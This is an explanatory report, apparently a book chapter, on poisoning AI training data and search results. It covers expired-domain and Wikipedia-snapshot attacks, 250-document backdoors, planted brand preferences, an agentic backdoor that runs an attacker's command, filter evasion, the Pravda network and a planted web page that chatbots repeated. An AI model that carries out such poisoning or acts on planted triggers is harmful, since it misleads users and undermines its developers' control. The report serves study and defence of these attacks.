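Sellers can attack online shops in the same way. Many shops recommend products by finding customers with similar tastes and averaging their ratings. A seller can open fake accounts that rate popular products much as real shoppers do, so that the recommender matches them with real customers. The seller then uses those accounts to give their own product five stars. Suppose 20 customers who resemble a shopper gave a blender an average of 2 stars. If 20 fake accounts match the shopper equally well and give the blender 5 stars, the predicted rating rises to 3.5.

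A company can defend itself by judging the people who give ratings as well as the ratings. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this on a program that learns to label messages as safe or unsafe. They trained it on only 200 messages, about 10 from each simulated user. Half of the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were "trolls", who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

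Their most effective method splits the training data into several parts. For each part, it trains a model on the other parts and compares that model's predictions for the part with the users' labels. If a user disagrees with the predictions too often, the method discards everything from that user. It then discards any remaining labels that disagree with the predictions and trains the final model on what is left.

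Ju and colleagues also tried the method against "gaslight trolls", who submit only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. The table gives the final model's error rate on new messages.

| What the method discards | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 12% | 28% |
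| Labels with a low combined score for label and user | 15% | 30% |
| All troll data, identified perfectly | 8% | 5% |

When all users were helpers, the method that removes both users and labels did little harm, raising the error rate from 4% without filtering to 5%. Against ordinary trolls, it caught 83% of the troll examples, but nearly half of what it discarded was not troll data.

Ju and colleagues then tested the combined score on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta. The score identified low-quality messages better than a method that judged each message separately. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot on the filtered messages, so this test doesn't show how much filtering would have improved it.

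Against gaslight trolls, every method that discarded data produced a worse model than no filtering did. One likely reason is that the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of the difficult messages to offset the trolls' wrong labels. The attacker who votes for answers about an imaginary animal, the wag, has the same advantage, because honest users have no reason to rate those answers.

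The company could limit how many ratings count from each account, as Bursztein recommended for Gmail. This would help against an attacker using one account, even if nobody can tell which ratings are false. An attacker could get around the limit by spreading 200 ratings over 200 accounts. Each account's history would be too short to look suspicious, so the company would have to look for groups of accounts that give similar ratings, as Ramachandran and colleagues did with webmail.

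## Planted web pages in training data

A company can limit how many ratings it accepts from each user of its chatbot, but it has far less control over the web pages that supply most of a language model's training text, because other people own and edit those pages. Research since 2023 has shown that an attacker could cheaply get material into widely used datasets and that 250 planted documents can create a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. It has also shown that a planted preference for one brand over another can partly survive later training. Researchers obtained these results with their own models and copies of the data, so it is still unproven that a spammer could change a commercial chatbot this way.

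### How a page becomes training text

Developers often start with Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies pages from across the web. Their programs extract the main text of each page and discard pages that look useless. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model, describes filters for pages that are too short or too long, contain too many symbols, repeat themselves or include common spam phrases. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents. Filtering left 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A person checking one document every second would need more than 300 years to review those that remained.

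Removing duplicates hinders a spammer who pastes the same advertisement on thousands of pages, but not one who words each page differently.

Some image datasets are published as a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, because storing billions of images is expensive and copyright or privacy rules may forbid sharing them. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. Other datasets are snapshots, which are copies of a site made at a particular time. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to attack each kind.

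### Buying expired domains

The content at the web addresses listed in a dataset can change after the list is published. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can register the name and put new images at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new owner's images with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who download the dataset see different content from the people who compiled it.

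The paper covers ten datasets of captioned images or labelled faces. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each for $60 a year or less, at 2023 prices. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled from about 0.01% of the images in some recent datasets to 0.6% in an old one, according to the paper's table (its text gives slightly higher figures). Old datasets are easier to attack because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. One dataset, COYO-700M, took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

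To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images in a dataset of 400 million (0.00025%) and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model then misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time, even though the attacker could not change any captions.

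The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used this method. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found only one. A company that hoarded domain names was using it to return an advertisement in place of every picture. The advertisement could have entered someone's training data, but apparently nobody had put it on the domain for that purpose.

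The proposed fix is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file so that any change to the file changes the code. The dataset's publisher lists the hash of each original image, and the downloading program discards any image whose hash doesn't match. The publishers of six of the ten datasets adopted this, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to check hashes to the most popular downloading program. But the check also discards images that a site's owner has merely resized or compressed. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Three large datasets released after the researchers first published their findings had no hashes.

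### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The other attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, works on text. Wikipedia's volunteers reverse much vandalism within minutes, but people who train models on Wikipedia normally use the snapshots it publishes twice a month. If an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot program copies it, the false text stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live site five minutes later.

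The attacker has to know when the program will reach the article. English Wikipedia starts its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and copying takes nearly a day. Several programs work in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in numerical order at a steady speed. The copying time tᵢ of article i is therefore predictable from the previous snapshot:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

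Here t₀ is the time the new snapshot starts, and the times marked "prev" are from the previous one. If a program reached the article on knee pain seven hours after the start last time, it will probably do so again.

Most of these predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time, which was uncertain by about another 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore expect to predict the copying time to within an hour. In 18 months of Wikipedia's records, about 32% of the edits that were reversed lasted longer than an hour. The attacker has to make the edit before the program copies the article, but late enough that it is unlikely to be reversed first. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who best balanced these risks could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The rates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made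 no edits, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on editing and bans on abusive users to keep a real attacker from reaching these rates.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two fixes. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when to edit. If volunteers take 2.5 hours to notice vandalism and copying takes 24 hours, a randomly timed edit to an article would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24). Or Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. About half of reversals happen within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave a fifth as much vandalism as waiting five minutes. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that the foundation adopted either fix.

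Common Crawl is harder to protect because nobody has a trusted copy of the whole web to calculate hashes from, and no team of volunteers corrects it.

### How 250 documents created a backdoor

Planted text is useful to a spammer only if there is enough of it to change the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to express the necessary amount as a percentage, which suggested that large models were safer because they train on more text.

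They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

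Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

Souly and colleagues tested for this by having each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger at the end. They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the words in a text are hard to predict:

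perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability a language model gives the i-th token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size tested, but with 100 the attack failed.

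The largest model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Their share of the training data was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. They were enough for both the smallest and the largest model. If success had depended on the percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest.

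Whether an attack needs a fixed number of planted pages or a fixed percentage of the dataset matters because spammers can count their own pages but don't know how large a company's dataset is. If they need a fixed percentage, a company that collects ten times as much text forces them to plant ten times as many pages. If a fixed number is enough, collecting more text doesn't make the attack harder, and it may help the spammers because the company's software visits more of the places where they have planted pages.

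Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack worked. In the other, Souly and colleagues poisoned the later training of two existing chat models so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

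The finding has important limits. Gibberish is one of the easiest behaviours to teach, and a model may need many more documents to learn something more complicated. The largest model tested is far smaller than today's leading ones, so no one knows whether 250 documents would be enough for those. Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, whereas a spammer's pages would first have to pass a developer's filters. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

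### Planted preferences for brands

A spammer is more likely to want a model to recommend a product than to produce gibberish. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested attacks that promote a chosen answer, using models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They took 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and chose one from each pair at random to promote. They also promoted the wrong answer to 50 factual comparisons, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

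For each pair, they generated 50 questions with answers. They used 40 in the poisoned training data, as conversations in which an assistant always favoured the chosen side, and kept 10 for testing. The attack had no trigger, so if it worked, the bias would affect anyone who asked about the two products.

Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models two rounds of clean training, as a developer would. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and the second was preference tuning, the step that thumbs-up votes can influence. Finally, the researchers compared the probabilities of two opposite answers to each test question. For example, the attack succeeded if the model gave a higher probability to "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" than to the same sentence with the names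 swapped.

After this training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted side more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. This is close to what a spammer wants, but a chatbot that gives a higher probability to one of two prepared sentences might not recommend the product in an open conversation. In the experiment with false ratings for an imaginary animal, the attack worked much better on two-choice questions than on open ones.

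Zhang and colleagues also planted three backdoors. One made the model produce gibberish and another made it repeat its confidential instructions, and these two persisted through the later training. The third, meant to make the model answer dangerous questions, did not persist, perhaps because the later training specifically taught the models to handle such questions safely. The gibberish backdoor worked even when poisoned text made up only 0.001% of the data. The researchers did not test the product bias at that level.

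In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used three of the same pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and poisoned 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. Some of their poisoned text had no "user" and "assistant" labels, so it looked more like ordinary web comments and would be harder to filter out. This text clearly shifted the models' preferences, but supervised fine-tuning removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift, while those with 709 million or more kept less than 15%.

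This is discouraging for spammers, since commercial chatbots are much larger and go through much more later training. But the largest model in the experiment had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue.

All these brands are also well known, so the poisoned text only had to change a comparison the model could already make. These experiments did not test whether poisoned text could make a model recommend an unknown product like the knee capsule.

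### Backdoors that survive, and attempts to remove them

Backdoors show the opposite trend with size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that they then trained to carry out tasks on a user's computer. When a trigger appeared, the model ran a command the attacker had chosen. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. It worked more often in larger models. In the largest, it still worked occasionally when poisoned text made up 0.0005% of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish.

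Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a fake technical note, mostly worked better than imitation conversations. A filter that looks for conversations in web text would miss these prose documents.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining rare associations through later training. This doesn't contradict the brand experiments, because a general preference between two brands affects answers to ordinary questions, so later training has more chance to correct it than a response to a trigger that never appears in that training. The largest model in the experiment had 4 billion parameters, so the experiment also doesn't show that the result about 250 documents holds for larger models.

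A developer who suspects a backdoor could keep training the model on clean text. When Souly and colleagues did this with the language-switching backdoor, the backdoor gradually became less reliable, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't test whether the backdoor still worked, so they wouldn't know when to stop.

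*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) proposes a way around this, which it compares to vaccination. The developer plants backdoors in the model, then trains it to ignore their triggers. Removing one backdoor can also suppress others, so this may disable an attacker's backdoor even if the developer never finds it. An attacker who knew about the method could try to design a backdoor that affects the model's internal activity differently from those the developer is likely to plant. It is also unclear how the method would help against a brand preference that has no trigger.

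### Getting past the filters

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set. They considered an attacker who uses software to post comments on other people's websites, and split the chance of success into three parts:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. The researchers did not post anything on live sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in the archived pages with planted questions and answers, and ran the pages through the programs that developers use. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the basic rules on length, repetition and so on. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the rest passed a test of quality. The last three figures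 multiply to 5.5%, so the result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. Most of the failures occur because the page has no comment section. By the same figures, an attacker who first found pages with comment sections would need to try only about 6,300. Some of those pages would require an account, and moderators might delete the comments before a crawler arrived.

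However, 250 comments may not be enough. That number comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens, most of them gibberish, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a test, this step removed the gibberish attack, the one for which 250 documents are known to work, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

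Advertisements turned out not to work for planting text in training data. A spammer can pay to place ads on thousands of sites, but advertising systems load them separately from the page, so their text doesn't appear in what crawlers collect.

### Pages that people have already planted

Opponents of AI have planted web pages for crawlers to collect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three tools built for this. One, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time. Another, Poison Fountain, gives them text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One Nepenthes page had got into FineWeb, a filtered dataset that developers use to train language models.

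Filters did little to stop the bad code. The researchers found invented facts, misused commands or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples from Poison Fountain. Yet 93.6% of its code passed a public filtering process, compared with 95.0% of real code. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of maze pages that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%. These filters check whether a document is well formed but not whether it is true, so a fluent page of false praise for a product would probably pass.

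The 564 pages may not have changed any model, even though they outnumber the experiment's 250 documents. Those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, while the activists' pages contain many unrelated errors. Developers' filters may also have removed most of the pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* shows that planted pages reach the archives, but it did not find a chatbot that had learned from them.

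Unlike the activists, who want to damage AI models, spammers want to sell something. The clearest example of a commercial campaign may not have involved training data. According to *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), a consumer programme on the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV exposed services that planted web content to get fake brands into the answers of Chinese AI assistants. An assistant that searches the web could have repeated that content without being trained on it. The same uncertainty applies to the Pravda network, a group of propaganda sites that some researchers believe target training data.

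## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect on chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of automated websites that copy pro-Russian news and propaganda, translate it into dozens of languages and publish millions of articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them, so some researchers think the sites are meant to influence AI models, a tactic called LLM (large language model) grooming. One 2025 audit found that chatbots repeated false claims from the network in a third of their answers. Another study that year found a rate of 5% and attributed this to a shortage of reliable web pages. Most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers worded their questions. Neither study shows that a model learned anything from Pravda in training.

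### A network with almost no readers

VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024, when it knew of five sites aimed at European countries. It traces the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. A year later, the American Sunlight Project counted 97 sites on 182 domains and subdomains (*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, 2025). They targeted countries in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and North America as well as Europe, and some were about an organisation or a politician, such as NATO or Emmanuel Macron. The network copies all its articles from Russian media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram.

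To estimate the output, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours. The average was 213.4 per site. Over 97 sites and a year of 48-hour periods, this gives

213.4 × 97 × 182.5 = 3.8 million articles

The group's own figure is "more than 3.6 million". Both numbers are rough, because the Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles in the sample. Without that site, the estimate would be about 2 million. But the sample also missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The Decoder and others later gave 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024, but the group extrapolated that figure from a few days in early 2025.

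The Pravda network's US site received 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, their scrolling often failed, and pictures overlapped. A Chinese page for readers in Taiwan spelled BRICS, the group of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", an error from automatic translation of Russian.

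The American Sunlight Project inferred that the network's intended audience was the crawlers that collect pages for search engines and training datasets, and coined the term "LLM grooming" for this. It also dated the network's start to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. But United24 Media's *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots* dates the launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The two may be dating different parts of the network, but the timing is weak evidence about the intended audience either way.

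Other motives would also explain the number of articles. The American Sunlight Project suggested that the network might want people to see the same claim in many places, because repetition makes claims more believable, or might want other sites to quote it. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, found that Wikipedia contributors do use Pravda sites as sources. The people running the network may also be paid for volume, and so have little reason to fix the sites' scrolling.

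In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This is the most direct statement of intent, but it shows only that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, not that Pravda's operators had it in mind.

### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the audit that made the network famous, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). The audit tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. United24 Media reports that Sadeghi and Blachez worded each claim in three styles, which they called innocent, leading and malign, and collected 450 answers.

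In a June 2024 audit that used similar prompt styles, NewsGuard explained that a neutral prompt asks for the facts, a leading prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for more information, and a malign prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce disinformation. One of the 15 claims was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. A neutral prompt would ask whether he had, a leading one might ask why, and a malign one might request a news article announcing the ban.

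The chatbots repeated false claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. When asked directly whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots presented the claim as fact and cited Pravda articles. The claim came from a video that a Russian influence operation had staged.

But only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article, and some of those refuted the claim. Since about 151 answers repeated a false claim, at least 95 did so without linking to Pravda. Two of the chatbots cited no sources, so some of those answers may still have drawn on the network. Others could have picked up the same claim from RT or Telegram, where Pravda gets its material. The 33.5% is therefore the rate at which chatbots repeated claims that Pravda had published, whether or not they got them from Pravda. NewsGuard's 2024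 audit had found a similar rate, 31.8%, for an earlier set of 19 Russian claims, so the chatbots may have been bad at handling Russian disinformation in general.

### The data-void explanation

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok with 13 questions. Five came from the NewsGuard audit. Three were general questions on topics that reputable media had covered thoroughly, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, for example by asking whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers put each question to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

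Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, which are questions that few or no reliable web pages cover. If only Pravda has written about NATO instructors in Odesa, a chatbot searching for them will find Pravda's articles. The researchers argue that if grooming had succeeded, chatbots would have cited Pravda on all kinds of questions, which is not what they found.

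| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| General | 96 | 0 |
| From NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Based on obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Whether Pravda was cited depended on the chatbot as well as the question. Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 citations and cited Pravda every time it answered three of the questions. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it. An obscure question was not enough by itself, since two of the five produced no Pravda citations from any chatbot. The researchers also inferred where the voids were from how specific the questions were, not by counting the reliable pages on each topic.

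Data voids explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and cited Pravda in none of them, and only four of the 21 used Pravda links as support. The other 17 could have come from different websites, from training data or from the model's own errors. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots are unlikely to have invented the answers, because several gave the same false ones and none made up web addresses, but they did not test the alternatives.

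Even when a chatbot did not support the claim, it often treated Pravda as an ordinary source. Of the 30 answers that cited the network without supporting the claim, ten described "conflicting reports", and only one identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

### Why the two rates differ

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims, each in innocent, leading and malign styles | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions |
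| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.5% | 5% |
| Linked to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The studies nearly agree on how often chatbots link to Pravda. Leaving out the three general questions raises the 8% to 11%. They differ much more on how often chatbots endorse the false claims, and the wording of the prompt affects that most. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malign, while the other study used no similar prompts. As an invented example, if a chatbot repeated a false claim in 5% of its answers to innocent prompts, 35% to leading ones and 60% to malign ones, it would score 33% in NewsGuard's audit and 5% in the other study. The same chatbot could therefore produce both results. Malign prompts also mainly test whether a chatbot refuses to write propaganda, and a chatbot can fail that test even if it was never exposed to Pravda's content.

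The choice of claims probably matters too. NewsGuard picked 15 of the 207 false claims it had found on the network, and Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard relied on obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters. They also complain that it didn't publish its full list of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, so others can't recalculate its rate for innocent questions alone.

They also accuse NewsGuard of mixing answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published breakdown lists debunked claims separately, so this would inflate the 33.5% only if NewsGuard put answers in the wrong category. NewsGuard also put non-committal answers in their own category, while Alyukov and colleagues classified every answer as either supporting the claim or not. Neither study counted non-committal answers as repeating the claim, so this difference is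 unlikely to explain much of the gap.

Some data voids may also have closed between the tests. Alyukov and colleagues ran theirs nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit. By then, chatbots could find articles debunking the claims. In an informal test that November, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found no Pravda citations. ChatGPT and Copilot called two of NewsGuard's claims false and linked to fact-checkers. We would expect this if publicity fills data voids, but the companies may also have changed their search systems, and the test was too small to tell.

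Data voids and deliberate manipulation can occur together. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the two studies do not contradict each other because propaganda is most successful on questions that few others cover. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) says that hostile states may be targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media have covered the subject, and that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure topics. Publishing so indiscriminately will fill some voids even without targeting them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such targeting.

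Neither study settles what happens in other languages. Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English. According to NewsGuard's *Reports*, chatbots in a later comparison spread pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Pravda publishes in many languages that have far fewer reliable news sources than English, so English tests could understate its effect.

### Training or live search?

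Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that Pravda's articles had entered the chatbots' training data. Sadeghi and Blachez had written of "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots found the articles through live search. The difference matters because a company can immediately block a site from its chatbot's searches, but blocking the site does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

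A link to a Pravda page is good evidence that the chatbot retrieved the page. For instance, the question about NATO instructors in Odesa was based on a story that Pravda published five weeks before the test. Copilot's model was unlikely to have been trained on that story, yet Copilot cited Pravda in all eight answers.

To test for an effect of training, researchers could turn off web search and ask again. If the chatbot still repeated the claim, it probably learned it in training, though perhaps from RT rather than Pravda. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with Pravda's pages and one without, and compare their answers. Graf and colleagues made this kind of comparison with planted text about brands, but not with Pravda. The concentration of citations on obscure questions doesn't show whether training had an effect, because a model trained on Pravda would also be most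 likely to repeat its claims on topics with little other text.

The closest thing to such evidence from 2026 is DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), which searched Common Crawl. The archive held only 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The chatbots in NewsGuard's audit are therefore unlikely to have learned much from Pravda through Common Crawl, though companies also collect pages themselves. Newer models could have trained on far more Pravda articles.

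DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article to see whether the model would reproduce the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article about supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It did not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A text's presence in Common Crawl therefore does not guarantee that a model will memorise it, or even that a developer will train on it.

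DFRLab could not run a useful version of this test on Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. A model that completes an RT article also would not necessarily endorse its claims when someone asks about them. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but its evidence on Pravda shows only that the network's articles are in the archive. It also cites the finding about 250 documents, which applies no better to Pravda's varied articles than to the activists' pages.

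A result more relevant to commercial spammers is that Llama reproduced phone numbers and addresses from press releases connected with Glassbridge. Glassbridge is a group of Chinese PR firms that distribute state propaganda and also sell publicity to businesses. Most of its own articles never reached Common Crawl, because its websites load their text with JavaScript, which the archive's crawler does not run. The press releases were ordinary web text, so the archive included them.

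### Blocking the network

At least one developer has acted on the suspicion that Pravda targets training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents an open language model, describes removing websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtering Russian-language text by topic. The developers believed they were the first to filter Russian state propaganda in this way. They cite NewsGuard's one-third figure as one reason, but the filtering makes sense even if that figure is wrong, because they lose little by discarding copied propaganda.

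Blocking websites works less well against the claims themselves, because they also appear on other sites. In *SWARM* (2026), by Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, trained reviewers checked whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported common Russian propaganda narratives. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that did, partly because mainstream sites also carried such material. Language models that read the pages did better, but the best scored only 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding every such page with no false alarms. Smaller models often flagged pages that merely discussed a narrative, so a filter using them could discard the fact-checks that would fill a data void.

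## One false web page: the BBC's hot-dog test and Google's spam rules

Anyone with a website can exploit a data void, not only a network that publishes millions of articles. In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published one false page about himself, and ChatGPT and two of Google's AI tools repeated its claims within a day. In controlled tests the same year, planted articles often got into AI answers about invented subjects, but much less often into answers about a widely debated question or which keyboard to buy. In May, Google added the manipulation of AI answers to its definition of spam. The new rule is hard to apply because honest site owners use many of the same techniques.

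### Twenty minutes of writing

Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had received a tip about how easy it was to manipulate AI tools. To test this, he published a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website and ranked himself first. This took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. By the next day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above its search results) were presenting his claim as fact.

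The title of Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*, mislabels the test. Developers don't retrain a chatbot overnight, so the systems must have found the page through live search. In at least one case, the page's influence was short-lived. On 25 February, a reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which described the page as deliberately fake and the "2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship" as nonexistent. By then, news outlets had reported on the test, so the false page was no longer the only source on the subject.

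Germain also looked for more harmful cases. ForkLog's *Google Intensifies Efforts Against AI Search Manipulation* quotes him as saying he found biased answers about health and personal finance in ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries. He blamed the bias on companies promoting themselves, but he had to infer their motives, so this is weaker evidence of spamming than his own page.

### Why the page had no competition

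Germain chose a subject with little competition. Gizmodo noted that Google's data showed practically no search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists. The model had one detailed source and no other page that contradicted it. A page that promotes a knee supplement has to compete with medical sites, shops and newspapers, some of which will contradict it.

A void can fill with false information even if nobody is trying to deceive an AI system. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) describes how Perplexity, an AI search service, reported a "Perspective" update to Google's ranking software in September 2025. The update never happened. Perplexity cited two articles from marketing agencies' blogs, both apparently written by AI, and other sites had copied the story. This was an accident rather than spam, unless somebody planted the first article to mislead chatbots.

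Germain's test shows that one false page can be enough, but not how often. If we count it as one success in one attempt, a standard statistical method (the Wilson interval) puts the true success rate between 21% and 100%. That range assumes his topic was typical, but it was unusually easy. We are also less likely to hear about failed tests, because they make weaker news stories.

### Twenty-seven planted articles

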